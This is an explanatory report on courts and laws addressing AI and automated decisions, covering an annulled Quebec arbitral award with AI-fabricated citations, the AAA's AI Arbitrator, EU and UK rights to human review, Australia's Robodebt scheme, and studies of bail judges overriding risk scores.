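Companies that agree to arbitrate accept a decision that courts usually will not check for mistakes, partly because the companies can choose who makes it. If that person has an AI tool do some of the work, the losing side may object that its chosen arbitrator didn't really decide the case. In April 2026 a Canadian court set aside an award for this reason. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI*, calls it the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

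### A missed deadline and five sources that did not exist

The Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026) concerned Osman, a care centre in Montreal. Osman had signed contracts with a public health authority in August 2019, but its first resident did not arrive until July 2022. It claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for the years in between, when it had kept beds available.

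A national agreement between the health ministry and ARIHQ, an association that represents such centres, gave Osman 90 days to dispute a refusal in writing. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021, and ARIHQ sent the notice in August 2024. The parties had to choose an arbitrator from a list of ten people, and they chose Michel Jeanniot. He heard half a day of argument about the deadline and dismissed the claim on 8 August 2025 because the notice was late.

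To show that parties may agree on such a deadline, his award cited a scholarly article, three court decisions and an earlier arbitral award, none of which existed. The reference numbers given for the three court decisions belonged to unrelated cases. A real decision with a number similar to the one given for the arbitral award did concern a 30-day limit, but that limit came from Quebec's Labour Code, not from a contract. Jeanniot's own reasoning cited no other legal authorities. All his other case citations were in the parts of the award that summarised the parties' arguments.

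Osman and ARIHQ asked the court to annul the award on two grounds. The first was public policy. Quebec's Civil Code forbids contracts from changing the time limits for lawsuits, and the limit for breach of contract is three years. They argued that a 90-day deadline violated this rule.

Justice Martin Sheehan rejected this argument. An arbitrator's error of law is not a ground for annulment in Quebec, even if the law is a rule of public policy. A court may step in only if the outcome itself conflicts with fundamental principles, and this outcome did not. Quebec's Court of Appeal had already upheld a construction contract that required contractors to give notice of a claim within 120 days. The court treated the notice as a step a contractor must take before it has any right to sue, so the deadline did not shorten the time for suing.

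The second ground was that the arbitrator had not followed the agreed procedure. The health authority replied that Quebec's list of grounds for annulment doesn't mention AI. Sheehan agreed, but reasoned that parties who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that arbitrator, so an arbitrator who hands over part of the decision has departed from the agreed procedure.

Under the test Sheehan applied, a breach justifies annulment only if it is significant. The court then weighs how far the breach undermined the integrity of the proceedings and how far it affected the award. A technical slip that could not have changed anything is not enough. The invented sources were central to the reasoning, and a party could reasonably believe that Jeanniot would have reconsidered if he had checked them. Sheehan annulled the award and gave the parties 60 days to choose a new arbitrator.

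His conclusion that the breach had probably had a significant impact on the outcome is the hardest to defend, because the Court of Appeal decision he had just relied on supports the same outcome. A careful arbitrator might well have found that decision and dismissed the claim, and the new arbitrator may dismiss it too.

But to establish what a careful arbitrator would have decided, a court would have to work through the law of the case, which comes close to reviewing the merits. Sheehan largely avoided this by asking what a party could reasonably believe. English courts would probably demand more. Mayer Brown notes that a party challenging an award there for serious irregularity must show that the arbitrator might well have reached a different conclusion had the irregularity not occurred.

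### Why an arbitrator may not delegate

The court relied on a legal maxim, *delegatus non potest delegare*, which means that someone given a power may not pass it on without permission. Sheehan gave four reasons for applying the maxim to arbitrators.

The parties choose an arbitrator for her expertise, experience and availability, and they lose the benefit of that choice if someone else decides. She must also keep her deliberations secret, so that the award reflects only her opinion. Typing the details of a case into an AI tool may breach that duty. People may also lose faith in a justice system if they think an opaque machine is making the decisions.

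The remaining reason is that an arbitrator who leaves the written justification to someone else may never discover that their first impression was wrong. Quebec's Court of Appeal had observed in an earlier case that judges often discover such mistakes only when they try to justify that impression.

Jeanniot's account differs from what the court inferred. Sheehan concluded from the invented sources that Jeanniot had delegated his authority and given up checking the result. Sheehan had no expert evidence that Jeanniot had used AI, but held that he didn't need any because civil cases require proof only on the balance of probabilities. According to Mayer Brown, Jeanniot told the journal *Global Arbitration Review* that he had drafted the award himself and then asked a legal AI tool to add authorities without changing the substance. He admitted that he had not checked the authorities it added.

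Invented sources prove that an arbitrator didn't check his citations, but not that he let software decide the case. If Jeanniot's account is right, he made the decision himself and delegated only part of the justification. That is less serious, but it still defeats the purpose of writing reasons, because a genuine search might have turned up a decision against the view he already held, and the tool instead supplied support for it.

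Under the ruling, arbitrators may still use clerks, research assistants and translators, and consult colleagues, as long as they remain responsible for the reasons. Sheehan also saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, and noted that lawyers already use such tools to summarise documents, transcribe recordings, improve wording and search for precedents. He added that an award might survive if the arbitrator had used AI only minimally or on a less important issue.

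Suppose an arbitrator is deciding whether the foundry hid text on its quote page to mislead the pump firm's agent. She could have a program find every email about the page and correct the grammar in her draft, but she could not ask it who should win and copy the answer into her award. Asking it for the best objections to her draft is harder to classify, but it resembles consulting a colleague if she weighs the objections herself and the tool keeps the file confidential.

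Courts elsewhere may follow Quebec's approach. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* points out that Quebec's rule on procedure closely mirrors one of the New York Convention's grounds for refusing to enforce a foreign award.

### LaPaglia v Valve

An American court could have addressed the same question four months earlier, but dismissed the case for another reason. John LaPaglia accused Valve, which runs the online game store Steam, of using its market power to overcharge him by an estimated $3,266.72. An arbitrator, Michael Saydah, heard his claim together with those of 22 other customers and ruled for Valve in January 2025.

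In *Petition to Vacate Arbitration Award*, Morrow (2025) asked a federal court in California, on LaPaglia's behalf, to set the award aside. She argued that Saydah had combined the claims without the consent the contract required, had refused to admit an expert report on Valve's market share, and had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI. The contract promised a decision with reasons by "a neutral arbitrator", so she argued that an arbitrator who relied on AI exceeded his powers.

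The evidence that he had done so was circumstantial. The hearing lasted ten days and produced a 2,000-page transcript, but Saydah issued his 29-page award only 15 days after the last brief, over Christmas and New Year. He was due to leave for the Galápagos Islands the day he issued it. During a break in the hearing, he had mentioned using ChatGPT to write an article about an aviation club. The award also contained unsourced statements that, according to the petition, nobody had made at the hearing. One was that the gaming platform Roblox was doing well with "horror elements". A law clerk pasted that passage into ChatGPT, which classified it as probably AI-generated.

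The evidence that Saydah relied on AI is much weaker than the evidence in Quebec, where anyone could look up the citations and find that they were false. Some arbitrators write quickly, and asking a chatbot who wrote a paragraph is not a reliable test. The petition called Roblox a children's game with no horror elements, but Roblox hosts games made by its users, and some of them are horror games. LaPaglia had a better complaint if Saydah relied on facts that neither side had put in evidence, but that would be a problem whether or not he used AI.

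Valve's reply, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), attacked the other side's research. Another arbitrator had recently sanctioned LaPaglia's counsel for a filing with AI-fabricated citations. The petition also cited an 1853 Virginia case as the source of a passage about arbitrators who delegate their authority, but the case did not contain that passage.

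In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the US District Court for the Southern District of California dismissed LaPaglia's petition on 9 December for lack of jurisdiction. The Federal Arbitration Act lists the grounds for setting aside an award but doesn't by itself give federal courts the power to hear the case. The petition raised no separate question of federal law. LaPaglia and Valve were from different states, but that gives a federal court jurisdiction only if more than $75,000 is at stake. The award was $0, and the court could not count what he had claimed in the arbitration or might win in a new one. Even tripled, as antitrust law allows, his damages would have been less than $10,000.

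The court therefore didn't decide whether Saydah had used AI, or whether using it would have exceeded his powers. According to Valve, a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award in June 2025. Law360's case page, *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), lists no coverage after the dismissal.

A challenge like the one in Quebec might fail in an American court even if the court had jurisdiction. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the law professor David Horton doubts that a hallucinated citation alone would overturn an award. Under *Oxford Health*, an award stands if the arbitrator was at least arguably interpreting the contract, however badly. The losing party would do better to argue that software rather than the arbitrator had interpreted the contract, but that is difficult to prove.

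### If both sides want an AI to decide

The Quebec parties had chosen a person and had not agreed to let software decide. If the pump firm and the foundry instead agreed in their contract that an AI system alone would settle any dispute worth less than $25,000, some of Sheehan's reasons against delegation would lose their force.

Respect for the parties' choice is now a reason to let the AI decide. Amy Schmitz, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, says the Federal Arbitration Act basically requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards according to their terms, but she thinks an award would be questionable if no human signed off on it. In France the parties' agreement would not be enough, because French law allows only a natural person to be an arbitrator. In January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill barring arbitrators from delegating decisions to generative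 AI, although Horton thinks a complete state ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with federal law.

Secrecy is less necessary for keeping other people's opinions out of the deliberations, because both companies asked for the AI's opinion. The companies would still need assurance that the system's operator could not influence the result or pass the foundry's prices to a competitor.

The argument about writing reasons still partly holds. An AI can produce reasons, and the two companies can check its citations, but the Court of Appeal valued writing because it makes the person deciding think again. A language model may also work through a problem before answering, though the reasons it gives may not be the ones that produced its answer.

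The two companies cannot waive the need for public confidence on everyone else's behalf. If the pump firm refuses to pay, the foundry will ask a public court to seize its assets, and the court may hesitate to do so based on a program's decision. It would have less reason to hesitate if both companies had lawyers and knew what they were agreeing to than if a bank had put the clause in a credit card contract. Sheehan also worried that AI handles discretion and changing human values badly, but that would matter little in a dispute about whether the price of a casting was $80 or $90.

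### How the AI Arbitrator works

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administered LaPaglia's case, now offers a service that combines an AI system with a human arbitrator. The AAA's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced its launch on 3 November 2025. The service at first handled only two-party construction disputes that the arbitrator could decide from documents, without witnesses. According to the AAA's *AAA-ICDR® to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, the system was trained on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined with examples labelled by experts.

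The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025) and its web page *AI Arbitrator* describe the process:

1. Both parties agree to use the service, either in their contract or after the dispute has begun. The party making the claim pays $2,500. If the other party refuses, the AAA refunds the money, and any arbitration they had already agreed to hold under AAA rules goes ahead in the ordinary way.
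2. Each side uploads its arguments and evidence. The system summarises them, and the parties can correct the summaries or comment on them.
3. The system selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's list. The arbitrator must disclose any conflicts of interest, and a party can object.
4. The system summarises the key issues for the arbitrator to edit. It then analyses those issues, and the arbitrator can comment on the analysis.
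5. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator can approve it, edit it or rewrite it.
6. The arbitrator signs the final award. The parties never see the draft or the system's analysis of the issues.

The AAA says on its web page that a human arbitrator always decides the case. Its rules describe the AI's role more openly. The parties consent to have the AI make a "preliminary decision", which the arbitrator then reviews, validates and finalises. That consent answers much of the objection that succeeded in Quebec, where nobody had agreed to let software help decide the case.

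The AAA claims that the service resolves cases 20–25% faster and costs 35–45% less. It gave similar figures before the launch, in *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* (October 2025), and attributed them to "early testing". As of March 2026 the service had issued no awards, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The AAA has since opened it to commercial disputes, but still only those with two parties and no witnesses. On its web page, the AAA now describes the savings as "early results" but doesn't say how many cases they come from.

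The AAA also told Bloomberg Government that the service could shorten a case from 60–75 days to 30–45 days. That 40–50% reduction is about twice the figure on the AAA's web page. Under the rules, the response to the claim and the three rounds of submissions can each take ten business days. If both sides use all their time, eight weeks will pass before the arbitrator gets their comments on the summaries.

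### When a signature becomes a formality

The arbitrator's review could become a formality. Suppose a small construction case normally takes an arbitrator 12 hours. If she reads all the evidence and reaches her own view before opening the draft award, she might save two or three hours of writing. If she reads only the draft and checks its citations, she might finish in two hours, but she would leave more of the decision to the software and miss any important document it had overlooked.

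The arbitrator sees the system's account of the key issues before she decides the case, which adds to the risk because it may shape what she looks for in the evidence. Researchers have studied bail judges who use risk scores to learn whether people in her position reliably catch a system's mistakes. The AAA could test its own arbitrators with practice cases in which the draft award contains a planted error, such as a missed payment or a misread clause.

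A losing party has some legal protection if the arbitrator signs the draft without reading it. The party agreed to a process in which a human reviews the draft, so it could argue that the arbitrator exceeded her powers. In *USAA Savings Bank v. Goff*, the credit card case, the Seventh Circuit sent the dispute back because the arbitrator had refused to do a review the contract required.

The losing party would have trouble proving that the arbitrator had skipped her review of the AI's draft. It cannot compare the draft with the final award, and under the rules it agrees not to call the arbitrator or the AAA's staff to testify. The AAA also decides which case documents are too confidential to release. An invented citation might reveal the problem, as it did in Quebec, but there would be none if the system cited only real cases. The AAA could keep the draft, a record of which documents the arbitrator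 opened and a list of her changes, and agree to show them to a judge if a party challenges the award.

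## The right to have an automated decision reviewed by a person

Companies that use the AAA's AI Arbitrator agree to let software draft the award, but a loan applicant rejected by a bank's software has usually had no say in how the bank decides. The applicant isn't the principal, since the bank uses the software to make its own decisions, and the bank may be satisfied with the result. European law still gives the applicant a way to reopen the decision.

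### What Article 22 covers

The right to have a person review an automated decision comes from Article 22 of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), better known as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It protects individuals, not companies, so a foundry company that loses an order because of a decision by a pump firm's AI agent cannot use it, although a self-employed metalworker might be able to.

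Article 22 applies to a decision about a person that is based solely on automated processing and that has legal effects for her or affects her to a similar degree. Examples in the regulation's preamble are software that rejects an online credit application or a job applicant with no human involvement. Software that chooses which shoes to advertise to a person would not normally affect her enough for the article to apply.

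An organisation may make such a decision only if:

- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises it and protects her rights;
- she has explicitly consented.

If the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, it must at least let the person affected obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply if the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records or ethnic origin.

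The applicant can argue that the bank got the decision wrong, which makes this a right to merits review. She doesn't need a listed ground such as fraud or bias, as the loser of an arbitration would. But the bank carries out the review itself, and Article 22 doesn't require it to change its decision. She can take a breach of the GDPR to a regulator or a court, but neither would normally decide whether she deserves the loan.

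### SCHUFA: when a score is already a decision

A lender refused a loan to a German woman, called OQ in the court papers, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely someone is to repay a loan by comparing them with people who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and broadly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that lenders, not SCHUFA, make the decisions.

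If that were right, OQ could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it generally doesn't know how SCHUFA calculates scores.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) closed this gap in December 2023 with *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refuse a loan to a consumer whose score is too low. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) describes the judgment as the CJEU's first interpretation of Article 22.

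In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the bank had formal authority over the loan, but the court looked at who had real authority. The court didn't say how strongly a score must influence the decision. A bank that rejects 98% of applicants with low scores is clearly covered. If its staff also look at savings and job history and reject only 60%, whether it is covered is much less certain.

The CJEU also held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether Germany's credit scoring law provided one, and noted that that court had serious doubts.

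### Dun & Bradstreet: enough explanation to argue with

An applicant who doesn't know why she was turned down has little to contest. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. But the information the agency later gave her, including a score, indicated that her credit was very good. The agency explained only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting".

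An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, then decided that the agency had done its duty, although the agency had told CK nothing more. She went back to court. An expert appointed by the second court thought that to check the agency's account, she needed the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over a year.

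The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) gave her a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency might say, for example, that she would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. If she had actually lived there for five, she would know to contest the agency's record of how long she had lived there.

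This kind of explanation is less useful if the agency has her address right but she thinks the length of her stay should not matter. She also cannot easily tell whether the explanation is true, which was the Vienna court's main worry. The CJEU responded by requiring a company that claims the information contains trade secrets to give it to the regulator or the court, which can check it and decide how much the person may see. The CJEU also held that EU law doesn't allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which generally denied people access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

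### The AI Act gives the power to staff

The EU's AI Act of 2024 gives the power to override to a different group, the employees who oversee the AI system. The European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces the current wording, which covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit assessment. The company that supplies such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the employees must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, "disregard, override or reverse" that output, and stop the system safely with a button or something similar.

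Stopping a system, like revoking an agent's authority, leaves its earlier decisions standing, so a bank's employee would have to reverse those separately.

Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces, though awareness alone may not protect them from it. For systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, the Act bars anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

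The AI Act gives the rejected applicant herself less. Article 86, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, entitles her to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to have the decision changed. It applies even if a person made the final decision, a case that Article 22 of the GDPR generally doesn't cover.

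The rules for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. National Law Review lists employment, education and credit assessment among the Annex III uses, and medical devices and machinery among the regulated products.

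### Proposals to loosen Article 22, and Britain's replacement

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new wording would list the situations in which automated decisions are allowed and make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision instead. This would give companies certainty, since a person could make almost any decision that software makes about a contract. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

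The EU's member states, which negotiate through the Council, seemed to agree with the critics on this point. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council draft that appeared to remove the changes to Article 22's structure. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the Council approved its position on the package on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had yet to adopt its own position, after which the two must agree on a final text with the Commission. Until then, the 2016 wording of Article 22 remains the law.

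Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* reports that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in the UK GDPR. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* made this change, which took effect in February 2026. The new articles let organisations make significant decisions by software without proving that one of the EU's three exceptions applies. Decisions that use sensitive data still need explicit consent or a substantial public interest.

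In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them respond, provide human intervention if they ask for it, and let them contest the outcome. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement" and requires organisations to consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers can issue regulations on what counts as meaningful.

| | EU GDPR, Article 22 | UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | EU AI Act, Article 14 |
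|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The person affected | The person affected | Staff who oversee the system |
| Starting point | Prohibited, with three exceptions | Allowed with safeguards, but restricted for sensitive data | Allowed if people can oversee the system |
| If a person makes the final decision | Usually doesn't apply | Doesn't apply if that person's role is meaningful | Still applies |
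| In effect | Since 2018 | Since February 2026 | From December 2027 or August 2028 |

In Britain, the operator that refused CK would not have to show that it needed software to assess a €10 contract. She could still demand a review, but she would have to know about that right and think it worth using for a phone contract. The British approach therefore depends more on people complaining and on how their complaints are handled.

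### Whether anyone really reviews the decision

A company can appear to comply with these laws by paying someone to click "confirm". If the click counts as human involvement, the decision is no longer solely automated and the applicant loses her rights under Article 22. If she has already asked for a review, the review may consist only of that click.

Under joint guidelines that EU data protection regulators revised in 2018, human involvement must be more than a token gesture, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision. If an employee routinely applies the software's results without influencing them, the decision still falls under Article 22. A reviewer who responds to a challenge must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new that the applicant provides. Liu and Xu (2025) similarly argue in *Human-controllable AI* that human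 choices must actually shape the outcome, though they acknowledge that "meaningful human control" has no agreed definition.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this standard in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had investigated before taking action. The court held that Uber had not shown that the staff's involvement was much more than symbolic, so the drivers could rely on their rights concerning automated decisions.

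Courts and regulators need evidence to tell a real review from a nominal one, and the simplest evidence is how much time the reviewer has for each case. An employee who reviews 200 cases in an eight-hour day has an average of 2.4 minutes for each. That may be enough to correct a wrong date of birth, but it is hardly enough to read a year of bank statements.

The share of decisions that reviewers change is harder to interpret. If they change 1% of refusals, they may be approving the rest without looking, or the software may be right 99% of the time. A company could test this by having reviewers decide a random sample of cases before they see the software's answer. If they disagree with the software in 15% of those cases but change only 1% after seeing its answer, the answer is probably influencing them. The test shows whether reviewers are exercising their own judgment, but not whether they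 or the software are right.

The regulators' standard is demanding enough as written, but compliance is hard to check because the organisation usually holds the evidence. An applicant who is refused a second time can't tell how long anyone spent on the review. A legal duty to keep records of review times and reasons would help regulators more than applicants.

### Robodebt: careful arithmetic under a wrong rule

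Even a conscientious reviewer can confirm a wrong decision if she applies the same faulty rule as the software. Australia's government applied such a rule to hundreds of thousands of people between 2015 and 2019 through a welfare debt scheme known as Robodebt.

Australian welfare payments depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The scheme compared the annual income that employers had reported to the tax office with what the person had told the welfare agency, and asked her to explain any difference. If she didn't respond, or couldn't find payslips that might be several years old, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as her income for every fortnight.

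Suppose, with simplified rates, that a student's benefit is $500 a fortnight, reduced by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above $100 in that fortnight. She receives it for 13 fortnights while she has no income, then finds a job and earns $26,000 in the other 13 fortnights of the year. Her payments were correct. Averaging spreads her earnings over the whole year, at $1,000 a fortnight. That income would have cut each payment by $450, so the system calculates a debt of 13 × $450, or $5,850. Averaging gives the right answer for someone with a steady income, but people on welfare often have irregular work.

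When Justice Bernard Murphy of Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in June 2021, he said the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

People could ask for a review throughout, and many who did had their debts reduced or cancelled, but each successful review helped only the person who had asked for it. From 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled in several cases that averaged income could not by itself prove a debt. An appeal might have produced a binding ruling, but the government didn't appeal and kept averaging income. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same complaint could not read them.

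The same thing happened in court at first. When Madeleine Masterton, a nurse, challenged her debt in early 2019, the government recalculated it and dropped it, leaving the court little to decide. Deanna Amato's case later that year ended the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaging had not given it a proper basis for claiming she owed money. Days earlier it had announced that it would stop raising debts solely by averaging, and in May 2020 it promised refunds.

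A Royal Commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in July 2023. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging didn't fit the legislation, but the proposal Cabinet received the next year didn't mention that the law would need to change. The commission recommended that government bodies explain their automated decisions in plain language, offer a clear route to review, and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also wanted the tribunal to publish decisions with important legal conclusions, so that one person's successful appeal could help others.

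The 2021 settlement included $112 million in compensation, on top of refunds and cancelled debts. The claimants sought more because of the Royal Commission's evidence about what officials had known, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further $475 million.

### Reopening one decision or all of them

An organisation that finds a mistake in one decision should check whether the same cause could have affected other decisions. If the credit agency had recorded CK's date of birth wrongly, it would need to correct only her score. If its formula gave too much weight to how long people had lived at their addresses, it would need to recalculate every score it had calculated with that formula. If one employer had sent the tax office bad data, only that employer's staff would need new assessments.

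Complaints can reveal a common cause but not how many people it has affected, because people who complain are not a random sample. Suppose 30 people challenge their debts and 27 win. The agency could check a random sample of 200 people who never complained. If 120 of their debts were wrong, it could estimate that about 60% of all unchallenged debts were wrong, give or take 7 percentage points. Robodebt's managers would have learned far more about the scale of the problem from such a sample than from another thousand individual reviews.

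Bias in credit scores, like bias in the pump firm's orders, is seldom visible in a single decision. A regulator with access to many scores can check whether the software scores women lower than equally reliable men. Because Article 22 is a prohibition, the regulator can act against an unlawful system without waiting for a complaint.

Cancelling every affected decision will also cancel some that were right. Some of the people who got refunds in Australia had probably been overpaid. The government could have recalculated each debt from real payslips. It had collected about $1,970 per person on average, so if each recalculation cost $300, redoing them all would have paid for itself only if more than about 15% of the money was really owed. This calculation leaves out the time people would have spent searching for old payslips and the unfairness of making them disprove debts that the government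 had never established.

People who benefited from a mistaken decision may have relied on it. Suppose a bank corrects its scoring formula and finds that it wrongly refused 500 loans and granted 300 it should have refused. It can invite the 500 rejected applicants to apply again. The 300 borrowers have probably spent the money, and if they answered the bank's questions honestly, the bank has little reason to demand early repayment. It can use the corrected formula the next time they apply.

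## Whether human overrides improve decisions: bail judges and risk scores

European and British rights to human review are based on the hope that a person will correct the software's mistakes. But a reviewer can also replace a right decision with a wrong one, and it is usually hard to tell which has happened. Researchers have studied this closely in American bail hearings, where judges see a risk score and can ignore it.

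After an arrest in the United States, a judge or another court official decides whether the defendant must wait for trial in jail. The judge can release the defendant on a promise to return, add conditions such as regular check-ins, or set cash bail, which the defendant must pay to get out. Because defendants have not been convicted, judges are supposed to release most of them while limiting the risk that they miss a court date or commit a new crime.

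One widely used score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the defendant's age and criminal record, but not race or gender. It rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new crime from 1 to 6, and flags a raised risk of violence. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that a second formula turns these ratings into a recommendation, which the judge may accept, modify or ignore. PBS Wisconsin reported on a hearing for a man who had three pending cases and had missed a court date. The prosecution wanted a $300 bond. The official hearing the case called the decision "a close call" and released him without bond, as the assessment recommended.

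Researchers say a judge overrides the recommendation when the judge departs from it. The term is slightly loose here because the recommendation has no effect until the judge acts.

### Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or commit a new crime, a misconduct rate of 15%. The software would also have released 80, including 70 of the same people, nine of whom were among the 12. The judge jailed the other ten, so nobody knows how they would have behaved. The software's rate could have been anywhere from about 11%, if all ten had behaved well, to about 24%, if none had, so it is impossible to tell from the records whether the judge or the software chose better.

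Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, partly got around this problem using data from New York City, where some judges were much more lenient than others with similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose later conduct was known, and had an algorithm choose which of them to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. In one simulation, the algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime.

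The New York judges had never seen this algorithm's predictions, so we can learn little from the result about what happens when a judge sees a score and overrides it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied that question using 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city from October 2016 to March 2020. The judges worked in rotating shifts, so a defendant's judge depended on the time of arrest. Among people arrested at similar times, the assignment was as good as random.

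Their method has four steps:

1. Take all defendants whose risk score is at or below some cutoff.
2. For each judge, calculate the share of that group the judge released, and the misconduct rate among those released.
3. Draw a line through the judges' results and extend it to a release rate of 100%. The end of the line estimates the misconduct rate if the court had released everyone up to the cutoff.
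4. Repeat this for other cutoffs, then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

The third step estimates how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. This estimate is fairly reliable when some judges release nearly everyone in the group, because the line then doesn't have to extend far. The fourth step separates skill from leniency. A judge who wants to release more people than the software recommends, but ranks them by risk in the same order, will do exactly as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

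Without the random assignment, the researchers could have said only that somewhere between 0% and 98% of the judges did worse than the algorithm.

### Nine judges in ten did worse than the algorithm

The city's software recommended jail for about 16% of defendants. Judges released more than half of those defendants and jailed 12% of the people it recommended releasing. Overall, they overrode 18% of its recommendations.

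Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges had higher misconduct rates than the algorithm would have had at the same release rate. On average the judges' overrides added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate, an increase of about 15%. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

They also estimate that 69% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is much less certain than the 90% figure. Its standard error is 14 points rather than 6, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to almost all of the judges.

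The researchers also estimate that if the judges had released everyone, the misconduct rate among released defendants would have fallen from 15.9% to 14.7%, but the number of incidents would have risen. The judges released 83 of every 100 defendants, which gives about 13 incidents, and releasing all 100 would have given about 15.

A higher misconduct rate would not show that the judges predicted misconduct badly if they had some other goal, but the law in this city allows them to consider only the risk of misconduct. Angelova and colleagues also repeated the analysis using only missed court dates, only new crimes, only violent crimes, and a measure weighted by the social cost of each offence, and the results were similar each time. A more sophisticated algorithm, of the kind Kleinberg and colleagues built, would have beaten 95% of the judges.

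However, these judges worked under poor conditions for careful review. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing. Hearings typically lasted less than five minutes, and the judges seldom asked the defendant anything. The result may not apply to a reviewer who spends an hour on a file. Angelova and colleagues published the paper in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the same main figures.

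### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override the algorithm less often than the others, and they had similar experience, politics and demographics. The only difference in background was that former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

The better and weaker judges used the facts behind the score, such as prior arrests, in nearly the same way, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm didn't have. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, though these facts predicted little. They gave too little weight to court staff's warnings that a defendant might be dangerous, which predicted more. They also set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often required treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

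The weaker judges also reacted to events unrelated to the case in front of them. In the four shifts after they handled the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. In most such cases, a different judge had released the person arrested. The better judges' release rate hardly changed after these cases.

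In a survey of 28 of the judges, the better ones put more weight on mental health, addiction and a defendant's finances when deciding on cash bail, and less on race. Angelova and colleagues suggest that courts could train judges to use the relevant facts and regularly tell them how the people they released behaved.

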